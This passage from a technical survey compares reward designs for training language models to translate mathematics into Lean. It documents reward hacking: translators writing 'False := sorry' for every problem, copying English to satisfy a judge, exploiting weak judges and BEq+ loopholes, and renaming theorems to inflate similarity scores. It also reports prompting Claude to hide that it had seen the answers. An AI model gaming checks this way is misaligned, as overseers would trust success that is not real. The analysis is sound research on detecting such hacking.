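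The reasoning set is much smaller, with 5,800 examples. It uses problems that already had a Lean statement written or reviewed by people, most of them from FormalMATH and the rest from miniF2F, ProofNet, PutnamBench and Compfiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received both the problem and the Lean statement, and wrote reasoning that leads from the problem to the statement. A template set the order of the steps: restate the problem, describe its logical structure, list the concepts, choose a type for each object, anticipate difficulties with Lean, find the Lean counterpart of each piece and assemble the statement. Claude was instructed to write about 4,000 words, not to discuss how to prove the theorem, and not to reveal that it had seen the answer. The traces are therefore reconstructed from a known answer, but each one ends in a statement that people had approved.

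The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a general reasoning model, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it first on the 183,000 pairs, with the reasoning left blank, and then on the 5,800 traces. They then trained it with GRPO on the same 5,800 problems, using DAPO's filter to remove groups of outputs with identical rewards. The model wrote 32 outputs per problem, compared with four in FormaRL, so a group was more likely to contain a success even under a strict reward.

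### Proving that two statements are equivalent

An output gets a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to the reference formalization under bidirectional extended definitional equivalence (BEq), and 0 otherwise. Two formal statements are equivalent under BEq if Lean can derive each from the other with a restricted set of tactics, the commands that make up a proof. The original version of BEq also lets a language model search for the derivation with eleven permitted tactics. Wu and colleagues allow only one, `exact?`, which searches Lean's library and any earlier theorems for a result that proves the goal in one step.

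Suppose the problem says that two real numbers have sum 10 and product 21, and asks for a proof that their squares add up to 58. To test an output, the program places it below the reference:

```lean
theorem ref (x y : ℝ) (hs : x + y = 10) (hp : x * y = 21) :
    x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 58 := by sorry

theorem out (a b : ℝ) (hp : a * b = 21) (hs : a + b = 10) :
    a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 58 := by exact?
```

Because the proof of `ref` is `sorry`, Lean accepts the reference without a real proof. The command `exact?` then searches for a proof of the output and finds `ref a b hs hp`, which applies the reference to a and b. Lean verifies this proof, and the program confirms that it uses `ref`. The two statements then swap roles, and `exact?` has to prove the reference from the output. Both directions succeed here, so the different names and the different order of the hypotheses do not affect the result.

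Now suppose the output has an additional hypothesis, a > 8. The two numbers are 3 and 7, so the hypotheses contradict each other and the statement is vacuous. It still compiles, a careless judge might accept it, and it follows from the reference. But deriving the reference from it would require a proof that x > 8, which nothing in the reference provides, so the output gets no reward. Persuasive text that might sway a judge doesn't help the translator here, because the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts proofs in both directions.

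The test also rejects some correct translations. For example, a = 10 − b means the same as a + b = 10, but `exact?` doesn't do the algebra that connects them. Wu and colleagues also checked 320 outputs with a 20-billion-parameter prover. The prover confirmed only three more as correct, and it took 12 minutes on eight GPUs, while `exact?` took three minutes on CPUs. However, both methods could miss the same correct translations.

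BEq+, a more permissive variant of the test, provides better evidence. It begins with `exact?` and then tries other fixed strategies. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) ran it on ProofNetVerif, a benchmark of labelled pairs of Lean statements, after correcting some of the labels. BEq+ recognized only 61.8% of the equivalent pairs, and `exact?` alone would presumably find fewer. In GRPO, a correct but unusual translation that is wrongly rejected gets a negative advantage whenever another output in its group passes. The model therefore learns the style of the references as well as their meaning.

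It also teaches their mistakes. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators found errors in 16.4% of the human-written statements from miniF2F and 38.5% of those from ProofNet, two of StepFun-Formalizer's training sources. Sometimes the error is already in the textbook. According to one of the sample problems that Wu and colleagues gave Claude, a function is constant if it is holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense) on an open set and its real part is constant. That is false if the set consists of two separate discs, because the function can be 0 on one and i on the other. The reference repeats the false claim, so a translator that added the missing condition, that the set is connected, would earn no reward.

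Softer comparisons allow rewording but are easier to satisfy. Su and colleagues ask a judge to compare the output with the reference statement without showing the judge the English problem, so errors in the reference affect its verdict too. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026), a student project at Stanford, needs no reference. Its reward, like ReLean's signal for meaning, is the similarity between the embeddings (vectors) of the original problem and a back-translation of the output. Training with this reward raised the average similarity on PutnamBench to 0.561, compared with 0.422 for supervised fine-tuning. This is weak evidence of more faithful translations, because similarity was also the training target and two sentences that differ by one "not" can have very similar embeddings.

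### How well StepFun-Formalizer translates

Wu and colleagues also use BEq for evaluation. Each cell gives the percentage of problems with at least one output equivalent to the reference, first for one attempt and then for 16.

| Model | ProverBench | CombiBench | FormalMATH-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 13.3 / 25.3 | 2.6 / 6.0 | 35.1 / 60.2 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 24.7 / 36.2 | 9.0 / 16.0 | 22.6 / 35.5 |
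| Claude 4 | 24.4 / 35.6 | 9.7 / 18.0 | 20.8 / 32.2 |
| StepFun-Formalizer, 7B | 25.1 / 37.9 | 5.2 / 11.0 | 38.3 / 61.2 |
| StepFun-Formalizer, 32B | 26.7 / 38.5 | 6.9 / 14.0 | 40.5 / 59.3 |

The smaller StepFun-Formalizer's clearest gain over Kimina-Autoformalizer is on ProverBench, where it scores almost twice as high with one attempt. On FormalMATH-Lite, it leads by three points with one attempt and by one point with 16. Kimina-Autoformalizer with voting scores 45.9% on FormalMATH-Lite, higher than the larger StepFun-Formalizer with a single output.

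The pattern is reversed against the general-purpose models. StepFun-Formalizer is far ahead of them on FormalMATH-Lite, about level on ProverBench and behind on CombiBench. Part of its lead on FormalMATH-Lite may come from style. The model had trained on thousands of other FormalMATH statements, with a reward for matching them under the same test that produces these scores. Claude 4 and o3-pro had no such training and could lose points for correct statements written in another form. The scores are therefore better for comparing versions of one model than for estimating how many translations are correct.

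Wu and colleagues made such comparisons by retraining the 7B model with one part of the recipe changed.

| Version | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 25.1 / 37.9 | 5.2 / 11.0 |
| Without the 183,000 pairs | 24.5 / 37.4 | 3.9 / 10.0 |
| Without the 5,800 reasoning traces | 21.8 / 25.3 | 5.3 / 6.0 |
| Reasoning copied from Claude 4 | 21.8 / 33.3 | 4.8 / 10.0 |
| Starting from Kimina-Autoformalizer | 21.4 / 30.5 | 4.3 / 8.0 |

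The large data set matters little. Leaving it out lowers the ProverBench score by 0.6 points with one attempt, which is about one of the 174 problems. Leaving out the reasoning traces lowers the score by 3.3 points with one attempt and 12.6 with 16. Without the traces, 15 further attempts add only 3.5 points, compared with 12.8 for the full recipe, so the model must be writing much the same statement each time. Reasoning seems to help mainly by making the attempts more varied. That would also help GRPO, because fewer groups would have identical rewards.

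The kind of reasoning matters too. For the version with copied reasoning, Claude 4 translated the problems without a template, and the group kept the traces that ended in a correct statement. One problem gives positive integers a and b with (11111 + a)(11111 − b) = 123456789 and asks for a proof that a − b is a multiple of 4. Claude expanded the product, computed 11111², simplified the equation and began working out remainders modulo 4, then wrote a correct Lean statement that used none of this. A translator trained on such traces learns to reason about solving the problem, which translation doesn't require, instead of about types and definitions.

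This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. With one attempt, Claude 4's statements matched the reference on only 10% to 24% of benchmark problems. Keeping only its successes would probably have left fewer and easier problems than the 5,800 in the template set, and that alone could have lowered the scores.

In a further test, both 7B translators formalized 10,000 random problems from NuminaMath-1.5, and the prover Kimina-Prover-7B made 16 attempts at each statement. It proved 4,940 of StepFun-Formalizer's statements and 4,549 of Kimina-Autoformalizer's, with StepFun-Formalizer ahead in every area except inequalities. Some of the difference may well reflect better translations, because a wrong condition often makes a theorem false and therefore unprovable. But a wrong condition can also make a theorem easier or vacuous, as happened with Mathesis, and the test counted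 any proved statement as a success without comparing it with the original problem.

A proof of the wrong theorem is still valid Lean, so a prover can learn from it. The group's small prover, trained on proofs of statements from both translators, solved 46.4% of FormalMATH-Lite with 32 attempts, compared with 45.4% for one trained on proofs of two sets of statements from Kimina-Autoformalizer.

### Drafting and criticizing in one output

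StepFun-Formalizer does not revise a statement after writing it. Chen and colleagues, from Renmin University of China and Alibaba, argue that a translator should also review its work. Their model, ReForm, writes a Lean statement, then a critique that compares it with the problem point by point and ends in a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". If the verdict is "incorrect", ReForm uses the earlier drafts and critiques to write a new statement. It stops when the verdict is "correct". It does all of this in one continuous output, without a compiler or second model.

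In one published example, the task is to find the value of x that minimizes x² − 14x + 3 and prove that it is 7. ReForm's first draft states that the expression at 7 is less than or equal to its value at every real x. The critique rejects this draft because it "does not explicitly state" that 7 is the minimizer. The objection is wrong as stated, because the inequality already means that 7 minimizes the expression. But the second draft improves on the first by adding that no other x reaches the same minimum, since the problem refers to a single value. The second critique approves this draft. An inaccurate critique can therefore still lead to a better formal statement, which makes it hard to define a good critique.

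General models don't work this way unprompted, so Chen and colleagues first created examples. A large Qwen3 model drafted, checked and redrafted translations for up to three rounds, using Lean to test whether each draft compiled. This produced 447,508 examples, 83% of which needed only one round. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on these examples. They then applied reinforcement learning on 2,048 problems of varied difficulty, with 16 outputs per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

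### A reward for each round

The final statement earns the same all-or-nothing reward as in FormaRL, with CriticLean-14B as the judge. That reward alone would not directly stop the model from writing empty critiques, so each critique also earns its own reward of 1 if a second judge, Qwen3-235B, agrees with its diagnosis and 0 otherwise. A critique that approves a flawed draft or faults a correct one earns 0.

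An output with T rounds then has T critique rewards, r₁ to r_T, followed by the reward for the final statement. Chen and colleagues combine them by working backwards from the end:

$$G_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1},\ r_{\min},\ r_{\max}\big)$$

The return G_t is the credit for step t. It is the step's reward plus the next step's return multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The clip keeps the result within the range of a single reward, here from 0 to 1. The final statement has no next step, so its return is its reward.

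Take an output with two rounds and a final statement, and let γ be 0.9. The first critique wrongly rejects a good draft (r₁ = 0), the second correctly approves the new draft (r₂ = 1), and the final statement is correct (r₃ = 1). Starting from the end:

- G₃ = 1.
- G₂ = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which the clip reduces to 1.
- G₁ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The algorithm computes advantages by pooling the returns from all steps of all outputs for the same problem and normalizing them as GRPO does. The next table shows this calculation for a group of three outputs, including the one just described, labeled B. In A, both critiques are accurate and the final statement is correct. In C, the first critique correctly finds an error, but the second approves a draft that is still wrong, so the final statement is wrong.

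| Output | Rewards | Returns | Advantages | Advantages without the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | +0.57, +0.57, +0.57 | +1.72, +0.77, −0.29 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | +0.32, +0.57, +0.57 | +0.55, +0.77, −0.29 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | +0.57, −1.87, −1.87 | −0.29, −1.47, −1.47 |

Without the clip, returns accumulate towards the start of an output, as the last column shows, reaching 2.71 for the first round of A. The final statement's return can never exceed 1, so it falls below the average, and training makes the correct final statements of A and B less likely. In the experiments, removing the clip lowered ReForm-8B's score on PutnamBench from 57.3% to 48.9%.

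With the clip, the critique rewards make little difference to outputs that end in success. B's mistaken critique still gets a positive advantage, because the success that follows lifts its return to 0.9. The critique rewards matter most in outputs that fail, such as C, where they separate the useful round from the harmful one. They should therefore help mainly on hard problems, and Chen and colleagues found this pattern. Removing the critique reward left the scores on miniF2F and ProofNet unchanged at 87.7% and 65.6%, but reduced the PutnamBench score from 57.3% to 52.1%. It also reduced the score on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 46.7% to 40.0%, a difference of two problems.

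The scheme gives a draft and its critique the same advantage, so in C the faulty first draft gets +0.57 along with the critique that exposed it. An error is not penalized as long as the critique in the same round catches it. This may partly explain why outputs grew during training from about 2,300 tokens to 4,800. The share of problems that ReForm settled in a single round fell from 86.3% to 70.6%, and a few outputs ran to four or five rounds, more than in any fine-tuning example. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model learning when another round is worthwhile. Scores rose over the same period, but some of the additional rounds may only repair mistakes that the reward did not discourage.

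### What the self-criticism is worth

The main evaluation counts an output as correct if it compiles and Qwen3-235B judges it faithful. All figures are percentages from a single attempt. Goedel-Formalizer-V2 is the strongest earlier translator in the comparison. The one-pass model learned from the same data as ReForm-8B but doesn't critique or revise its output.

| Translator | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
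|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 67.6 | 23.6 | 25.1 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 66.0 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 13.3 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, 8B | 81.1 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 26.7 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, 32B | 82.0 | 50.5 | 41.4 | 26.7 |
| One-pass model, 8B | 82.7 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| ReForm, 8B | 87.7 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 46.7 |
| ReForm, 32B | 91.4 | 70.4 | 62.3 | 66.7 |

Chen and colleagues report that the 32B model beats the best comparable translator by an average of 22.6 points. The 30 AIME problems count as much in this average as the 644 from PutnamBench. Without the AIME problems, the gain is still large, at 16.7 points.

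On ProofNet, the one-pass model already beats the 8B Goedel-Formalizer-V2 by almost 12 points, so about two thirds of ReForm-8B's lead there comes from something other than self-criticism, such as the training data. On PutnamBench, the one-pass model is slightly behind Goedel-Formalizer-V2, so self-criticism accounts for ReForm-8B's whole lead. Even before reinforcement learning, ReForm-8B scored nearly nine points higher than the one-pass model there.

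ReForm's advantage also comes more from preserving meaning than from producing statements that compile. Among the statements that compiled on ProofNet, the judge accepted 84% of those from ReForm-8B and 67% of those from the 8B Goedel-Formalizer-V2. On PutnamBench, it accepted 70% and 58%. Mathesis and FormaRL, by contrast, improved mostly because more of their statements compiled.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the judge, Qwen3-235B, also scored the critiques during reinforcement learning, and a version of it wrote the fine-tuning examples. ReForm may have picked up some of its preferences, although human reviewers later arrived at similar totals. Second, ReForm writes thousands of tokens for a statement that may need a hundred. Chen and colleagues call this comparable to one-pass translation because it takes only one call to the model, but a one-pass translator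 could use the same number of tokens to write many statements and choose among them by vote. Voting this way gained Kimina-Autoformalizer almost 11 points on FormalMATH-Lite, so it would be a stronger baseline than a single attempt.

In a later system, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the model can call two tools while it reasons about a problem. One checks a draft's syntax, and the other checks its consistency with the problem. The syntax tool determines exactly whether a draft compiles, a check that ReForm lacks. The consistency tool is riskier because, if the judge behind it also sets the reward, the model can keep submitting drafts until one passes, whether or not it is faithful.

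### Partial credit for partial equivalence

*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, October 2026) again used equivalence proofs as a reward, on a larger scale, to train an agent that formalizes research-level mathematics. The agent writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof over many turns, using Lean and search tools. It is built on Leanstral-1.5, an open-weight model from Mistral with 119 billion parameters. Training uses GRPO, with a reward only for the final file.

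To compare the agent's theorem with the reference, the group uses an extended BEq+. The ordinary version gives a yes-or-no answer and stops if the first direction fails. The extended version tries both directions separately. If only one succeeds, the agent's theorem is provably weaker or provably stronger than the reference, and this counts as a half match. A file that doesn't compile earns 0.05, and the others earn the following:

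| Proof | Theorem doesn't match | Half match | Full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1 |

(The range in the last cell depends on how close the proof's length is to that of the reference proof.)

Jana and colleagues designed the scale to reward the right theorem more than a finished proof, but it doesn't always do so. A correct theorem with an open proof earns 0.50, more than the 0.30 for a complete proof of an unrelated theorem. However, a complete proof of a half match earns 0.60, so an agent that can't prove the real theorem earns more by proving a weakened version than by stating the theorem correctly and leaving the proof open. The method doesn't magnify small differences in reward, because it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If three files in a group of four fail to compile and the fourth compiles with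 the wrong theorem and no complete proof, the fourth gets an advantage of 0.075 instead of the 1.73 it would get with the division.

The group also had to close a loophole in BEq+. Suppose the reference says that n + 0 = n for every natural number n, and the agent writes 3 + 0 = 3. The agent's statement follows from the reference as a special case. The reverse proof should fail, but Lean's automatic tactics can prove the reference without using the agent's statement, so BEq+ counts the two as equivalent. The extended version therefore tests whether either statement is provable on its own, and if so it counts both directions as failed. It makes an exception when `exact?` proved each statement by using the other. The safeguard also needs to cover half matches, because every theorem implies `True`, and a file that proved `True` could otherwise earn 0.60.

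After training, the agent stated the theorem faithfully in 39.0% of 771 test problems with four attempts, up from 28.7% for the untrained model with an optimized set of tools. A statement counted as faithful only if two language models agreed that it was. Far more of the problems, 94.8%, had at least one file that compiled. On the same problems, StepFun-Formalizer scored 5.7% and Kimina-Autoformalizer 4.9%. It is unclear how much of the gain from training comes from the BEq+ reward, because the training also included a fine-tuning stage and further changes to the tools.

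The loophole is one case of a general problem with testing whether two statements imply each other. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* that any two theorems Lean can prove imply each other, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, which now has a Lean proof. A stronger prover makes this worse because it can prove more theorems without help. In their tests, the original BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of pairs of unrelated but provable statements.

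BEq+ does far better on translations that models ordinarily produce. Li and colleagues found that it wrongly accepted only 10 of 934 non-equivalent pairs in ProofNetVerif, but 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs they built to test such checks. The ProofNetVerif result matters more for a benchmark, but the result on the constructed pairs matters more for a reward, because reinforcement learning makes whatever passes the check more common. The risk of wrongly accepting a translation is greatest when automatic tactics can prove the reference unaided, so it is smaller for hard contest problems than for AIProver, many of whose references come from the library that the tactics search.

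BEq+ misses true equivalences much more often than it accepts false ones, and its failure to find a proof is easy to mistake for evidence that two statements differ. When Jana and colleagues prepared training data, they compared BEq+ with a language-model judge on 16,570 statements, and the two disagreed on 24% of them. In 2,638 cases the judge accepted a statement that they say BEq+ "certifies as inequivalent". But BEq+ had only failed to find a proof of equivalence, as it did for more than a third of the equivalent pairs in ProofNetVerif, so some of those 2,638 statements are probably correct.

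Two newer checks address these errors. Li and colleagues' SemantEq accepts a pair only if a chain of permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library, turns each statement into the other. It checks whether the other statement contributed to the finished proof. It accepted none of the 100 test pairs and recognized 65.6% of the equivalent pairs in ProofNetVerif, slightly more than BEq+. It takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop, so it could serve as a reward, though it too would pass an output that copies a mistake in the reference.

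Yu, Wu and colleagues compare assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions, so two theorems don't count as equivalent merely because both are true. Their check is strict enough to treat a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 as different statements. It returns "equivalent" or "inequivalent" only when it has a proof, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Training could then exclude undecided outputs from their groups, whereas BEq gives them a zero and GRPO then treats them as mistakes.

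## Experiments that remove or replace part of the reward

A translator hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the checks instead of translating. The compiler and the judge each catch something the other misses, so training a translator with only one of them shows most directly how it would exploit that check. Huang and colleagues removed each check in turn from FormaRL, and the translator abandoned the task both times.

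### Training with the compiler alone

Without the judge, every output on ProofNet's 371 problems compiled, and the judge later found none of them faithful. The published example comes from an exercise about complex functions:

```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

This is valid Lean. `False` has no proof, but the compiler accepts it as a goal when `sorry` stands in for the proof. The statement has no variables, hypotheses or library names, so nothing in it can fail to compile. The model quickly learned to write the same statement for every problem. Only the theorem's name still relates to the problem, and the name's meaning doesn't affect whether the code compiles.

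Before training, the model's statements for ProofNet compiled less than 7% of the time, and each library name in a statement was another chance to fail. Suppose the model gets each name right 70% of the time. A statement with five names then compiles about 17% of the time, and one with no names almost always compiles. GRPO reinforces whatever compiles, so it favors shorter and emptier statements from the start. Once every output in a group compiles, all the advantages are zero, so the group's rewards do nothing to make the statements match the problem. A penalty for moving away from the starting model might have slowed this change, but FormaRL doesn't use one.

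A prover would reject a translation whose goal is `False`, because nobody can prove `False` without hypotheses. But a goal of `True` compiles just as reliably and is provable, and a few of Mathesis's translations had that goal.

### Training with the judge alone

When trained without the compiler reward, the model learned to put the English text of the problem into its answer. The judge approved 277 of the 371 outputs, but only one of the 371 compiled, and none passed both checks.

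The judge is prompted to check whether the two versions have exactly the same conditions and conclusions, and a copy of the problem meets that criterion. The judge is also instructed to reject a formal statement that is empty or "in a weird format", and comments are removed before judging, but these measures evidently weren't enough. The English must have been outside the comments, where it breaks Lean's syntax.

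A second judge might not have detected the copying either. In most of the group's experiments, DeepSeek-V3 gave the rewards and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did the evaluation. If this experiment used the same setup, both models accepted the copied English.

The results for the three rewards are as follows, in percent of ProofNet problems with one attempt each.

| Reward during training | Compile | Judge approves | Pass both |
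|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge only | 0.27 | 74.66 | 0 |
| Both | 35.58 | 57.14 | 26.15 |

The judge approved more outputs from the model that copied English than from the model trained on both checks, so evaluating the translators with the judge alone would have ranked the copying model first.

(The three runs may not share a starting point. Huang and colleagues name Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, but the compile rate in the last row is exactly that of their main model, which began as Qwen2.5-Coder. Both were poor at Lean, so this hardly affects the comparison.)

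### A vacuous statement from the full reward

The group also prints an output from the model trained on both checks, for an exercise in complex analysis. The task is to prove that f is constant if it is holomorphic on an open set and has a constant imaginary part. The output has one hypothesis for each condition and the right kind of conclusion, but both hypotheses are wrong.

Apart from an unused variable, the first hypothesis begins with `∀ (U : Set ℂ), IsOpen U ∧`, followed by a condition on how f behaves on U. The model wrote "U is open, and" instead of "if U is open, then", so the hypothesis states that every set of complex numbers is open. The set containing only 0 is not open, so no function f satisfies the hypothesis and the theorem is vacuous. The second hypothesis is meant to state that the imaginary part of f is constant. It actually states that if f takes the same value at two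 points, its imaginary parts at those points are equal, which is true of every function.

The example shows that a translator trained on both checks can still produce a vacuous statement, but it doesn't show that the judge rewarded one. The pass rates printed beside it are for the whole test set, and Huang and colleagues do not say whether this output passed either check. It may not even compile as printed, because it writes `Im` for the imaginary part, which Mathlib calls `Complex.im`.

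### Training with a weaker judge

If the judge approved everything, FormaRL's reward would become the compiler-only reward, so a weak judge should push the translator partway towards what compiler-only training produces. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing DeepSeek-V3 as the training judge with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell gives the percentage of 1,000 uproof problems with an output that compiled, then the percentage with one that also passed the judge.

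| Training judge | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 / 9.6 | 62.2 / 29.8 | 66.7 / 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.5 / 11.7 | 69.8 / 27.6 | 79.8 / 31.3 |

With the weaker judge, many more outputs compiled, but the share of compiled outputs that were faithful fell from 52% to 41% with one attempt and from 50% to 39% with 16. This fits the expectation that when a judge misses more errors, the reward depends more on compiling, and the translator gets better at producing outputs that compile. As with FormaRL's earlier drop on uproof, harder problems may account for part of the drop.

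The effect on the final score is less clear. The translator trained with the weaker judge scored higher with one attempt but lower with eight or 16. The gaps at one and 16 attempts were 21 and 23 problems out of 1,000, which could be chance, and the group reports only one result for each judge.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also the evaluator for both models. The model trained on its verdicts could have learned to make errors that Qwen tends to miss, and the evaluation would count those errors as successes. That model's scores may therefore be too high, and its lead with one attempt is the least reliable figure in the comparison. Even with any such advantage, it had a smaller share of its statements approved than the other model did.

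### When a compiler reward does not cause collapse

Fang and colleagues trained ReLean with each of its four signals alone, and no version collapsed. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of outputs that compiled, and the second is the percentage that both compiled and were judged faithful.

| Reward | Lean Workbook | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 15.9 / 14.7 | 11.2 / 9.8 |
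| Meaning | 17.3 / 16.8 | 17.1 / 15.3 |
| Terms | 20.1 / 18.5 | 15.6 / 14.8 |
| Edit distance | 24.9 / 24.6 | 17.8 / 17.5 |
| Compiling | 19.3 / 15.6 | 18.9 / 14.3 |
| All four | 28.3 / 26.6 | 23.1 / 19.2 |

The reward for compiling caused a mild version of FormaRL's problem. On Lean Workbook, it raised the compile rate by 3.4 points but the share of faithful translations by only 0.9 points. Among the outputs that compiled, the faithful share fell from 92% to 81%, and on ProofNet it fell from 88% to 76%. The edit-distance reward raised the compile rate on Lean Workbook more than the reward for compiling did. The references are real Lean code, so a model that imitates them also learns correct syntax.

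Three differences from FormaRL could explain why ReLean didn't start writing `False`. ReLean began as a fine-tuned translator, a penalty kept it close to that model, and its reward came from a learned predictor of whether a statement would compile instead of from the compiler. The predictor learned from pairs of ordinary translations, so it might not have given an empty statement a high score.

Starting with a competent model is probably not enough protection by itself. *CCrepairBench* (2025) describes a similar experiment on repairing C++ programs that don't compile. Before training, 63.9% of the model's repairs compiled and 49.9% were genuine, meaning a judge found they fixed the error properly. After training with no reward for genuine repairs, 97.0% compiled but only 0.9% were genuine. When genuine repairs earned 0.9 out of a possible reward of 1, the figures were 81.1% and 69.4%. A reward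 of 0.1 for genuine repairs was too small, and left the model worse than before training on both measures, at 33.5% and 27.6%.

In the workshop paper *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization*, Sorg (2025) trained translators with GRPO. The rewards combined the compiler's result with a measure of meaning, either equivalence to a reference under BEq or BEq+, or the similarity of embeddings, which needs no reference. Sorg reports that rewarding type-checking alone produces valid but vacuous Lean and invites reward hacking. The penalty seems to matter more, as Sorg found it important for keeping the translators' outputs from collapsing into a narrow range.

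The test problems came from RLMEval, a benchmark built from research-level Lean projects, and included 71 statements from a project on the consistency of an alternative set theory. The best model's compile rate rose from 17.29% to 26.01% with one attempt and from 76.41% to 85.46% with 50. Sorg described its gains under BEq and BEq+ as modest. Adding a measure of meaning to the reward prevented the collapse, but most of the improvement was still in compile rate.

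The best run used a version of the reward called "TripleEmbed", which apparently gives the embeddings more weight. A likely reason is that BEq gives 0 to nearly every output on problems this hard, while embedding similarity varies slightly between outputs. Every group therefore gives some signal, but that signal is useful only if the differences in similarity reflect meaning.

### Rewarding a round trip from English to Lean and back

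Shebzukhov's project from March 2026 gives the best view of what such a reward teaches, because it prints the outputs. It uses two models with 2 billion parameters, both fine-tuned on FineLeanCorpus, a public collection of 509,000 pairs of English and Lean statements. The translator f turns English into Lean, and the back-translator g turns Lean into English. For a problem s, the reward is the same cosine similarity that ReLean uses as its signal for meaning, with e as the encoder:

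$$C(s) = \cos\big(e(s),\ e(g(f(s)))\big)$$

A score of 1 means that the two English texts have the same embedding, and unrelated texts score near 0. The score uses neither the compiler nor a judge. Reinforcement learning updates only the translator, using GRPO on 7,700 new problems with eight outputs per problem and the usual penalty weight of 0.04.

On 700 problems held out from the same collection, the average score rose from 0.513 for the fine-tuned model to 0.669, a gain of 0.156, slightly more than on PutnamBench. (A second fine-tuned model, which saw its examples in random order instead of from easy to hard, scored 0.519 on the held-out problems, so the order made no difference.)

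Shebzukhov also measured how well each model predicts the reference statements. The cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions, rose only from 0.680 to 0.691, and Shebzukhov takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning did little harm. The rise would also be small if the model had changed only a few words in each output, and the published examples suggest that this often happened. In four of the nine comparisons, the two models' theorems are identical apart from names and opening lines.

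| Problem | Difference | Fine-tuned | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum of binomial coefficients | Theorem name | 0.311 | 0.923 |
| Writing k as a² + b² − c² | Theorem name | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| An inequality between fractions (Putnam 1982) | Names of theorem and hypotheses | 0.590 | 0.988 |
| Compact sets of rational numbers (Putnam 1968) | Theorem name and opening lines | 0.205 | 0.832 |

The fine-tuned model named the compact-sets theorem `prove`. After reinforcement learning, the name was `no_sequence_of_compact_sets_of_rational_numbers`. A theorem's name doesn't change its meaning, but it greatly affected the back-translator's output. The back-translator wrote English when the names were descriptive, but returned the Lean code almost unchanged when they were plain, and code matches an English sentence poorly. GRPO compares eight attempts at each problem, so any attempt with a more descriptive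 name would have scored higher than the others.

The four scores rose by 0.48 on average. A gain of that size from new names on a third of all problems would account for the whole improvement of 0.156. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how common the effect is. The average reward during training rose only from 0.82 to 0.88, which is another sign that the evaluation measures something besides translation. The same starting model scored 0.513 in the evaluation, which suggests that the back-translator behaved differently there.

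In the second row of the table, the back-translator returned the original problem exactly. It is not given the original, so the wording can only have come from the Lean text or from training on the same collection. The new name, `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k`, repeats the problem's opening words. Shebzukhov calls this a clear case of reward hacking, because a word-for-word copy gets a perfect reward regardless of the Lean's quality.

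The Lean translation in this case does have a flaw. The problem asks for positive integers a < b < c with k = a² + b² − c², but the translation uses natural numbers, and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the result would be negative. For k = 0, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 therefore satisfy the formal statement, although 1 + 4 − 9 is −4.

Errors of this kind go undetected in the round trip because English doesn't show types. In the 1982 Putnam problem, a, b, c and d are positive integers with a + c ≤ 1982 and a/b + c/d < 1, and the task is to prove that 1 − a/b − c/d is greater than 1/1983³. The translation again uses natural numbers, so Lean rounds every fraction down to an integer. Under the hypothesis `a / b + c / d < 1`, both fractions are therefore 0. Since 1/1983³ also rounds to 0, the theorem reduces to 1 > 0. The back-translator wrote the fractions in ordinary notation,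 which restored the original meaning, and this trivial theorem scored 0.988.

Another problem is to prove that the area ab/2 of a right triangle with whole-number sides is never a perfect square. In the translation, 1/2 is a whole-number division and equals 0, so the theorem falsely states that 0 is not a perfect square. The translation still scored 0.952. The reference in FineLeanCorpus makes the same mistake, so supervised fine-tuning would teach it too.

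The score can also miss an error that is visible in English. A 1993 Putnam problem asks for the smallest number n with a certain property, and the translator has to supply the answer. It wrote 1993 instead of 3987. The back-translation includes the wrong number, but the rest of the sentence matches so well that the score was still 0.937.

Text that isn't Lean can score higher than a correct Lean translation. Shebzukhov also fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters, which kept writing its reasoning in English instead of a formal statement, yet averaged 0.585 on the held-out problems, more than the smaller fine-tuned model. On the problem about compact sets, its English notes scored 0.688, while the smaller model's correct translation scored 0.205. FormaRL's model also learned to produce high-scoring text that wasn't Lean when it was trained without a compiler.

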